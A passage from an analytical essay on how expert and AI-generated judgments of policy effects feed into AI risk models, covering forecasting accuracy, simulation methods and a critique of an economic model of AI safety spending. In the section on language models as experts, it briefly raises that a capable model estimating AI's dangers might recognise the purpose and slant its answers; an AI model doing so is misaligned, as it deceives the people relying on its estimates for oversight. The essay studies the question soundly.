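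The forecasters may have expected too much because the models did well on written tests. Hong and colleagues note that the best models outperform experts on biology benchmarks. In the laboratory, the models gave people useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but got them right about as often as participants without it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

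Between the second and the eighth week, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Someone judging the effect of a policy that doesn't exist yet is like the participants without AI, because they have no experience of the thing they are judging.

### What the result did to forecasts of an outbreak

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the trial's results, again gave Parry and colleagues their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

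This change is small after such a large surprise, but defensible. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, while the outbreak question was about 2028 and also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help. Much of the 0.3% may therefore have had nothing to do with beginners using AI.

The forecasters also said what they would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 came out differently. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median for an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So they expected a tenfold rise in laboratory success, from 5% to 50%, to go with roughly a fourfold rise in risk. An analyst who assumed that halving laboratory success halves the risk would be claiming more than these forecasters believe. (Their answers are conditional forecasts, so some of the rise may reflect what a striking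 result would reveal about AI progress in general.)

Forecasters have sometimes expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and that it then did so. The laboratory forecasters overestimated what beginners would achieve with AI, which is different from what AI can do. A judged effect for 2028 depends on both quantities, and the two errors may or may not partly cancel.

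After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Given how much the models have improved since mid-2025, the forecasters may have lowered their estimates too far.

### Predicting experiments in social science

One trial can't show whether people generally overestimate effects. Social scientists have tested this far more often, because their experiments are cheap and they can ask colleagues to predict the results.

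DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast how well 15 treatments would motivate people to put effort into a task. Some treatments paid people for each unit of work, and others relied on psychology. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts.

Averaging works this well when people err in different directions. Suppose each of 20 experts has an independent error that is typically 15 percentage points, and all 20 also err by 10 points in the same direction. One expert is then typically off by 18 points. Averaging shrinks the independent part to about 3 points, so the average is typically off by between 10 and 11. Adding another thousand experts would not get it below 10. In the laboratory trial, most of the 77 forecasters erred on the same side, so the median did too.

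*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the largest collection of such forecasts. It covered all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for forecasting the results of studies. There were 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. The forecasters shared an error, overestimating the effects of treatments on average. But the average forecast for a treatment was "quite predictive" of its actual effect.

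*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) takes five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments, and compares their predictions with crude rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists did no better than the rules and often did worse. They also overestimated how well interventions work.

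The two findings can be reconciled, because forecasts can track effects closely and still be badly wrong about their size. Suppose three policies would cut losses by 5%, 10% and 15%, and a panel estimates 15%, 30% and 45%. The panel's estimates correlate perfectly with the true effects, but they are off by an average of 20 percentage points. A forecast of no effect for all three policies would be off by an average of only 10. Any panel that more than doubles the true effects will have a larger average error than a forecast of no effect.

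If analysts knew that a panel's estimates were always three times the real effect, they could divide them by three. Social scientists could estimate such a correction from past studies, but there are no such studies for AI policies. Judged effects were too high in both social science and the laboratory trial, so an analyst should at least test how the conclusion changes if the judged effect is twice the real one. For the identity rule, halving the check's efficacy from 50% to 25% cuts the policy effect from 27% to 13.5% and the yearly saving from $27 million to $13.5 million.

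### Whether experts rank better than they size

People who distrust judged effects often suggest using only their order. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar suggestion in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts. Two risk models might give very different figures for yearly damage but still rank interventions in the same order. Jackson and colleagues consider a shared ranking a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

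There is limited evidence that people can rank policies correctly by judging their effects. The average forecasts in DellaVigna and Vivalt's collection predicted results well, which would be very unlikely if they had put the treatments in roughly the wrong order. But those forecasts covered 66 projects on very different subjects, and telling a strong treatment from a weak one across that range is probably easier than ordering three similar policies. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, where all 15 treatments applied to the same task, experts as a group predicted the size of the results better than non-experts did, but not their order. That study therefore gives no reason to pay for experts if the aim is a ranking. Two risk models that use the same experts' answers will produce the same ranking whether or not it is right.

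A correct ranking can also be too little for a government to decide which policies are worth their cost. Suppose policy A costs $20 million a year and policy B costs $5 million, and experts say that A would cut annual losses of $100 million by 30% and B by 20%. Both look worth their cost. If both effects are really half as large, the experts have still ranked the policies correctly, but A costs $5 million a year more than it saves.

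The same studies give some guidance on whom to ask. DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, academic rank and field were not associated with accuracy, and DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that expertise in a field did not increase it. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. People who felt more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which is a problem for a panel where the most confident members tend to dominate the discussion. People who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, which supports weighting experts by their past accuracy.

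### Language models in place of experts

Because panels of people are slow and expensive, several groups have tried language models as a source of judged effects.

SaferAI used simulated experts to make estimates for its models of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues compared these with human estimates on the one scenario where nine human experts had also given them. The simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker completes a step. But they often predicted a much smaller increase from AI in quantities such as the number of attackers, and the gap between the simulated and human estimates of total risk widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially at high levels of AI ability.

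The models' lower figures aren't necessarily less accurate, since human experts expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial and may have done the same here. The narrower ranges are harder to defend, because the questions about very capable AI have the least evidence behind them. Because nobody knows the true values, the comparison can only show whether the models agree with nine people.

Participants in a workshop run by Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, had mixed feelings about using AI models to simulate experts. They wanted to know whether this could work because few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. But a model's estimates reflect its training data, and Jackson and colleagues cite research in which models favoured well-documented settings and disagreed with one another. They also worry about circularity, because the estimates of AI's dangers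 would come from the kind of system being assessed. A more capable model might recognise what its answers are for and slant them. Officials may also trust a human panel more than a model, even if the model is more accurate.

### Good at events that resolve soon

The strongest evidence in favour of the models comes from forecasting ordinary events, and it is also the main support for AIRO, the weekly dashboard of catastrophe forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the median answer of four leading models, each from a different family. In September 2026 its forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. Human experts who answered a similar question that spring gave 0.3% and 2%. The four models' answers for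 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Nobody can score the first of those figures for about four years, or the second for more than two decades, so the case for trusting them now rests on a benchmark, ForecastBench. It uses questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

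Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison of human and AI forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but some of its objections are fair. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were closer to looking things up than to forecasting. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, which suggests that the model had copied them.

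A live contest avoids relying on the old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. So on questions like these, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Pooling has limits here as well, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the top ten.

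These questions are of limited use for policy because they resolve within weeks or months and are about what will happen, rather than what difference something makes.

AIRO also asks each model for its forecasts on the assumption that AI advances faster than expected, which raised the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Its white paper adds preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios. Models have a weaker record on conditional forecasts like these. Alexander writes that when the institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully grasp the idea of a condition. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, but think models are still behind the top superforecasters at this.

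### Models that judge an effect directly

A few studies have used AI models to estimate effects. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares real people with AI simulations of them in the same five social science experiments. Where a treatment had no significant effect on the people, the simulations based on interviews also showed none. Simulations based on demographic facts or a short persona showed a significant positive effect, and those based on survey answers showed a significant negative one. An analyst using any of these other simulations would have reported a false effect, whose direction depended on the information used to build the simulation. Five experiments are too few to establish how often this happens.

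In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) use models to estimate how much harm AI policies would prevent. They start with short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A model rewrites each story as if a package of measures, such as labels on AI-written news or lessons in digital literacy, were in force. A model then scores both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for the number of people affected, and the drop in the scores counts as the harm prevented. Political manipulation alone has 31 possible measures, which can be combined into about two billion packages. A search program generates new packages from the best-scoring ones, also taking account of cost and public preferences.

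The researchers compared the scores with ratings from 109 people and found respectable correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number affected. But this comparison tested judgments of how bad a story was, not of how much the policy helped. The model had already decided the policy's effect when it wrote the new version of the story. Nobody checked that effect against anything, though a model that has to write a policy into a story may well write that it works.

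The results give some reason for suspicion. Packages chosen only to reduce harm contained 11 measures on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points. Packages that gave equal weight to harm, cost and public opinion contained only one or two measures, yet lowered severity by 1.28 points, nearly three quarters as much. For political manipulation, that package was a single rule that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. Such a rule seems unlikely to achieve most of the reduction that a dozen measures would.

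Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they offer the method as a way to find policies that deserve a proper evaluation. The method seems reasonable for that purpose. But a drop of 1.28 points on a five-point scale can't go into a risk model, because nobody knows what share of losses it represents.

None of these tests has compared a model's estimate of an AI policy's effect with a measured one. Alexander describes a way to get closer, in which an analyst has a model forecast every combination of the circumstances that might influence both the policy and the harm, and then changes only the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel but manageable for a model. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

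The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect, then compare it with a model's forecast. This should show whether the model can distinguish an effect from a coincidence, but not how well it can predict criminals' response to an identity check.

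## Carrying judged effects through a risk model

If experts think a policy would cut losses by twice as much as it really would, the error could reverse a decision or make no difference, depending on the other numbers in the risk model and how uncertain they are. A Monte Carlo simulation tests this by calculating the results for many combinations of values. It treats a judged effect like any other parameter, so the analyst has to give the effect a distribution.

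### One draw at a time

The identity rule's effect is the product of four parts, each with a low, a central and a high value. For efficacy these were 20%, 50% and 80%. A simple way to turn three such values into a distribution is a triangle, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the low value to the central one and then falls in a straight line to the high one. (This makes the low and high values absolute limits, which is more than most experts would claim.)

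The computer then draws one value for each part. The first draw might be 85% coverage, 80% compliance, 35% efficacy and 30% displacement, for an effect of 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.7 = 17%. The next might be 70%, 90%, 65% and 20%, for an effect of 33%. After many thousands of draws, the average effect is 24%, and the middle 90% of the results run from 13% to 36%.

The average is below the 27% that comes from multiplying the four central values because, for coverage, compliance and displacement, the unfavourable value is further from the central one than the favourable value is. With $100 million of losses at stake, using only central values would overstate the average saving by about $3 million a year.

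The range is also much narrower than the 4% to 65% that comes from setting all four parts to their low values and then to their high values. If the draws are independent, the chance that all four parts land in their worst tenths is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Far more often, a draw combines a bad value for one part with a decent value for another, as in the first draw above, where good coverage partly offset weak efficacy.

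Baseline losses are uncertain too, so the computer should calculate losses with and without the policy from the same baseline draw. The two draws in the first section had losses of $95 million and $172 million. With the two effects above, the rule saves $16 million in the first draw and $57 million in the second. If the analyst instead ran separate simulations with and without the rule, they might compare the $95 million with the $115 million that remains in the second draw under the rule. The rule would then seem to increase losses by $20 million, although it reduces them in every draw.

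### When the parts move together

Independence is an assumption, and often a bad one. A regulator with a small budget might get low compliance, sloppy checks and a rule full of gaps, all for the same reason. Or the parts might offset each other. If a strict check stops more professionals, and professionals are better at finding another route, high efficacy will come with high displacement. The same four triangles give these results:

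| How the parts are related | Average effect | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| All four turn out well or badly together | 26% | 8% to 50% |
| High efficacy always comes with high displacement | 23% | 16% to 30% |

The experts' answers about each part are the same in all three rows, so the analyst can't use them to choose a row, even though the range in the second is almost twice as wide as in the first. She has to ask further questions, such as "If compliance turned out to be only 70%, what efficacy would you expect?" She could also model the common cause by first drawing the regulator's budget and then drawing the four parts from distributions that depend on it.

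Dependence between the probabilities made a large difference to one estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates multiplied six probabilities, drawing each at random from survey answers, so one person's figure for the first step could be combined with another person's figure for the second. The products had a geometric mean of 1.6%, the essay's headline figure, and an ordinary average of 9.6%. Multiplying each person's own six answers instead gives 2.3% and 17.3%. Part of the gap arises because some people skipped questions. But people who gave a high probability for one step also tended to give high ones for others, and mixing answers from different people removes that correlation.

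Safety measures can also fail together. *What are the odds?* (2025) notes that in models where several layers of protection must all fail before a catastrophe, an analyst may assume four layers when there are really only two, because some depend on others. If each layer fails 10% of the time, four independent layers all fail once in 10,000 times, but two both fail once in 100. A policy that adds a fifth layer could reduce the risk by 90%, or not at all if the new layer fails whenever an old one does.

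A policy's effect can also depend on the baseline risk, so an expert's average estimate of the effect is not enough to calculate the average saving. Suppose losses without the identity rule are equally likely to be $40 million or $160 million a year, and an expert who thinks the rule's effect is equally likely to be 12% or 36% reports "24% on average". If the effect is unrelated to the losses, the average saving is $24 million a year. But losses may be high because good AI models are free to download, which also lets criminals easily avoid the identity check. If the 12% effect therefore always goes with the $160 million loss, the average saving falls to $17 million. If losses are instead high because criminals like the tools that the rule covers, the 36% effect goes with the $160 million loss, and the average saving rises to $31 million.

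Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the parameters in a draw from the same expert, so an optimist's answers stay together. But someone still has to decide how the parameters are related in that expert's beliefs.

More draws can't settle any of this, because they reduce only sampling error, the error from using a limited number of draws. Individual draws of the identity rule's effect typically differ from the average by 7 percentage points. With 100 draws, the calculated average is typically off by 0.7 points, and with a million it is off by 0.007 points. But if the parts tend to turn out well or badly together, an analyst who assumes they are independent will report an upper limit of 36% instead of 50%, even with a million draws.

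### How much to spend on preventing extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, carried a judged effect through a model with much higher stakes. He asks what share of its GDP a country should spend each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In slightly rearranged form, his risk function is

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)].

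Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever eliminate. The country spends a share s of its GDP every year for T years, so its total spending is T × s years of GDP. At the end of the T years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the eliminable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove.

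At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%. The values of φ and ξ are the judged effect, and Jones cites no evidence for either.

Spending more means consuming less now for a better chance of staying alive. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American agencies do, or about 180 years of average consumption. He reduces this to about 120 years because the danger comes ten years from now, when people have fewer years left, and because he discounts the future slightly. He leaves future generations out of the main calculation.

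The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 5.9% if money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk instead of half, or to 7.2% if spending one year's GDP removes only a fifth of the eliminable risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each of these values from a uniform distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely:

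| Parameter | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share that money can eliminate (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Effectiveness of spending (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The average is about half the baseline result because an unlucky combination of values can cut the best amount from 15.8% all the way to zero, while a lucky one rarely raises it by as much. (Each run finds the best amount for a country that knows all five values. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing them.)

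These figures have stayed the same through several versions. Jones repeated them in slides from August 2025 and still concludes, in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, also reported an average of slightly more than 8%, with zero in about a third of the runs.

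### When the best amount is zero

We can find out when Jones's model recommends spending nothing by looking at the first small amount. Spending a small share s of GDP reduces consumption by s. It also lowers the risk by about φ × δ₀ × ξ × T × s, because φ × δ₀ is the eliminable risk and ξ × T × s is roughly the share of it that the money removes. Multiplying by the 120 years of consumption that a life is worth turns this into a benefit. The first dollar isn't worth spending if the benefit is smaller than the cost, and since s appears on both sides, it cancels:

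ξ × T × (φ × δ₀ × 120) < 1.

Later dollars do less good than earlier ones, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none of them are. The part in brackets is what people would pay to remove all the eliminable risk. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If effectiveness is 10% instead of 50%, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. The same happens if money can eliminate only 10% of the risk.

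The approximation is a little rough, but the exact solution leads to the same conclusion. With everything else at baseline, the best amount to spend reaches zero when effectiveness falls to about 15%, or when the eliminable share falls to about 12%. At 20% effectiveness, it was still 7.2% of GDP, so lowering effectiveness, which nobody has measured, by about five percentage points changes the result from a huge national programme to no programme.

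### Ten years of benefit and one year of cost

The derivation also suggests a mistake in the model. The benefit contains the factor T because the country spends the money every year for ten years. The cost should contain it for the same reason, but the model counts only one year's loss of consumption.

By Jones's own figures, eliminating the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.2 years of GDP. The supposedly optimal programme in the baseline result spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. It eliminates only a third of the risk, which is worth 0.4 years of GDP, so it costs about four times as much as it is worth.

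If the cost also runs for ten years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending. The left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount at baseline is nothing. When T is ten, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% is the right answer for someone who thinks the risk is 10%, not 1%. For a risk of 5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP, which the paper gives for a risk of 0.5%. Jones mentions a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those estimates still has a case for spending a lot. With the other values at baseline, there is no such case if the risk is below about 2.4%.

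The same correction would leave more than four fifths of the 10 million runs at zero, instead of a third. The large number of runs did not protect against the mistake, because every run repeats it. It only ensures that the 33.1% matches what the equation implies to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### What a flat range asserts

A uniform distribution implies strong claims, even though it looks like a modest way to say "we don't know". Drawing φ evenly from 0% to 100% implies that money can eliminate half of the risk of extinction from AI on average, and that there is an 80% chance it can eliminate at least a fifth. Someone who had no idea would have no reason to believe either claim.

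The result also depends on the scale on which the distribution is flat. Jones's range implies about a 15% chance that effectiveness is below 15%, the level at which the best amount reaches zero in his equation. Another analyst might be unsure even of the order of magnitude, and consider a value between 0.1% and 1% as likely as one between 1% and 10% or between 10% and 100%. That distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale, and it puts nearly three quarters of the probability below 15%. The two analysts would give a government very different advice, though neither has any data.

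Both ranges start at zero, so they rule out the possibility that spending makes things worse. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an "oom" is a factor of ten), pointed out that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If some of the accusers are right, the range for effectiveness should extend below zero. The optimal spending in any run of the model still couldn't be negative, but a government that has to choose how much to spend before it knows whether the spending helps would have to count the possible harm as well as the benefit.

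Jones also draws φ and ξ independently. But if spending can't fully remove a danger, it probably also reduces that danger slowly, so low values of φ and ξ are likely to occur together more often than in his runs.

### What the money would buy

These distributions are hard to improve because the model doesn't specify what the money would be spent on. In the baseline case, spending 1% of American GDP, or about $310 billion a year, for ten years lowers the risk by 3.3%. An expert can't judge whether that reduction is too high or too low without knowing whether the money goes to research, inspectors, secure data centres or compensation for companies that agree to slow down.

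Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises this in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He praises the boldness of Jones's paper and says that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. But he doubts the comparison with Covid-19, which Jones uses to argue that countries will pay a lot to avoid deaths. Lashkari says that in the pandemic, the deaths and the cost of preventing them were both well defined. For AI, he says, it is less clear what the investment would be.

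Lashkari also questions whether a country can choose its spending on safety separately from how fast it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. In Jones's model, future income grows at the same rate no matter how much the country spends on safety. If the money pays for a slowdown, the country also gives up some of that growth, and the lost income could easily exceed the cost of the programme. Safety spending could also speed up development, because research that makes AI systems more reliable may make them more useful. The spending would then be cheaper than it looks, but the risk might arrive sooner. Jones's list of strategies in the August slides begins with slowing down and investing in safety research, which combines the two choices that his model treats separately.

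This is a serious objection to using the model for any particular policy. It is a weaker objection to the general argument that a small chance of everyone dying justifies spending a lot of money, provided that the money can buy something effective.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with asteroids, for which the remedy is much better defined. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on such work and that this halved the risk of a devastating impact. On these figures, the country spent about $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save over ten years, a tenth of the value Jones uses. She concludes that spending on this kind of danger is far below what Jones's approach would recommend.

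But the halving is a judged effect, and Chevalier calls it a back-of-the-envelope guess. If the programme had reduced the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the same spending would imply about $3.7 million per life, five times as much. The result depends this heavily on a guess even though the technology is known and has been tested successfully in space.

She also warns that other countries may leave the spending to the United States, or respond to American limits on AI by developing it faster themselves. Spending by one country could therefore be much less effective than spending by the whole world, and Jones's model doesn't specify which it describes.

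### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer changes when an input changes. In the simplest version, the analyst sets one input to its low value and then its high value, while keeping the others at their central values. For the identity rule, efficacy made the most difference.

Another method is to calculate how much of the spread in the simulation's results each input causes. With independent draws, efficacy accounts for about 70% of the variance (the usual measure of spread), displacement for 15%, coverage for 10% and compliance for 5%. If a trial with hired testers established that efficacy was exactly 50%, the middle 90% of results would narrow from 13–36% to about 18–30%. An equally good study of compliance would barely change the range. This breakdown is probably the most useful result of a simulation whose inputs are judgments, because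 it shows where to spend money on evidence. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models in this way to decide which tests of AI systems to run next.

Jones's paper varies one input at a time:

| Input | Values tested | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0.5%, 2% | 8.3, 23.2 |
| Share that money can eliminate | 20%, 80% | 5.9, 20.8 |
| Effectiveness of spending | 20%, 80% | 7.2, 12.5 |
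| Value of a life | $5 million, $15 million | 8.3, 20.2 |
| Years until the danger | 5, 20 | 16.9, 10.2 |

The best amount to spend is highest when effectiveness is in the middle of its range, because spending that does little isn't worth much, and when spending works very well, a small amount is enough. As effectiveness increases from 15% to 99%, the best amount rises from zero to about 16%, then falls to about 7%. Effectiveness therefore seems to matter least if an analyst looks only at the gap between its two results, which are 5.3 points apart but both below the baseline of 15.8%.

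Changing one input at a time also misses combinations, which can make the case for spending look more secure than it is. Every result in the table is above 5% of GDP, but Jones's equation gives zero if the eliminable share and the effectiveness are both 20%. That is how a third of the runs could end at zero when none of the single changes did. An analyst should therefore also vary the judged inputs in pairs, or look at which values the zero runs have in common.

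Sensitivity analysis tests only values within the ranges that someone has supplied. In the identity rule, displacement ranges from 10% to 50% and appears to matter much less than efficacy. If criminals can download an equally good model for free, displacement might be 90%. The rule's effect would then be 3.6%, lower than in any of the thousands of draws. With a range from 10% to 90%, displacement would matter nearly as much as efficacy. An overconfident expert who gives too narrow a range makes her input look unimportant, which discourages others from checking it.

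## Reporting a judged figure without false precision

The simulation gives an analyst an average effect, several possible ranges and a list of the inputs that matter most. A minister deciding on the identity rule may read only one sentence about these results. Some critics think she shouldn't be given figures based on judgment at all, while others think the usual substitutes, words such as "significant", are worse.

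### The case against passing on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a government that limits its citizens' freedom must give reasons those citizens could reasonably accept, especially when the limits burden some people much more than others. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would mostly hurt the people who stood to benefit from open models. An expert's estimate of 10% is not a reason for such a ban unless the expert can explain how they arrived at it.

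Narayanan and Kapoor say an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI could come from three places. The first is past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate. Nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. After months of trying to persuade one another in a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

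Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't settle who is right, because the usual scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show that this forecaster is worse.

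This overstates the difficulty. The two forecasters in the calculation answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answer the same questions, about a hundred thousand are enough, or roughly a thousand if every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%. But a good record on a thousand unlikely events still wouldn't show that someone can judge the risk from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this point. They compare relying on such a record to trusting an election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land.

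They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Even an exaggeration from 0.01% to 1% matters, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk is enough to justify drastic measures.

### How much of this applies to a policy's effect

A government should explain a judged figure as fully as any other. A company that has to pay for identity checks is entitled to know why the government thinks the checks will stop anyone.

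An analyst can compare most parts of the identity rule's effect with past cases, because other industries check their customers' identities and governments have restricted other dangerous goods. She has far fewer useful comparisons if the policy is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, such as extinction.

The difficulty of scoring rare events mostly doesn't apply here, because stopping a quarter of 200 attempts isn't a rare event. A worse problem is that nobody will ever observe the same year both with and without the rule. There is still reason to suspect bias, but a different one. The people who know most about a policy are often those who proposed it, and judged effects have tended to be too high where researchers could check them.

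A reader commenting below the essay also objects that the risk "without safety measures" has no clear meaning for AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. The commenter thinks this makes probabilities of AI catastrophe useless. An analyst assessing a single rule can manage the problem by comparing the rule with whatever companies would do without it.

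Narayanan and Kapoor also have to judge the effects of policies. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks "by how much?" It is a good question, though she has an interest in the matter because she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

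### What words hide

Hickman objects to words mainly because people read them differently. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give an example with serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success", by which its author meant "not too good". President Kennedy took the phrase to mean the odds were favourable.

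Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These three beliefs contradict each other. Multiplying the 1% chance of the attack by the one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

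Verbal estimates are also hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, someone can look for the mistake. That is much harder if the model predicted only that damage would rise "significantly".

Giving a number doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it, though. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that policymakers turn experts' numbers back into the vague fears the experts started with.

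Their case against using a bare probability of extinction to justify a law seems convincing. It is weaker when the rule is moderate and people can examine the parts of the estimate one by one, and they themselves accept forecasts for lower-stakes decisions.

### Certainty that nobody has

The economist Charles Manski objects instead to reporting a figure without a range. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes how the Congressional Budget Office told Congress in 2010 that a health care reform would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The office's 25-page letter gave no range. A former director of the office replied that the reform would raise the deficit by $562 billion, also without a range.

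Manski calls such cases "dueling certitudes". Another case concerned the cost of reducing American cocaine consumption by 1%. The research organisation RAND estimated that this would take an extra $783 million spent on control in the producing countries, or $34 million on treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting the drug near its source would achieve the same reduction for a few tens of millions. One official cited the first study in Congress to argue for treatment, and a subcommittee chairman cited the second to argue for interception. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found neither study usable, because each depended on unsupported assumptions.

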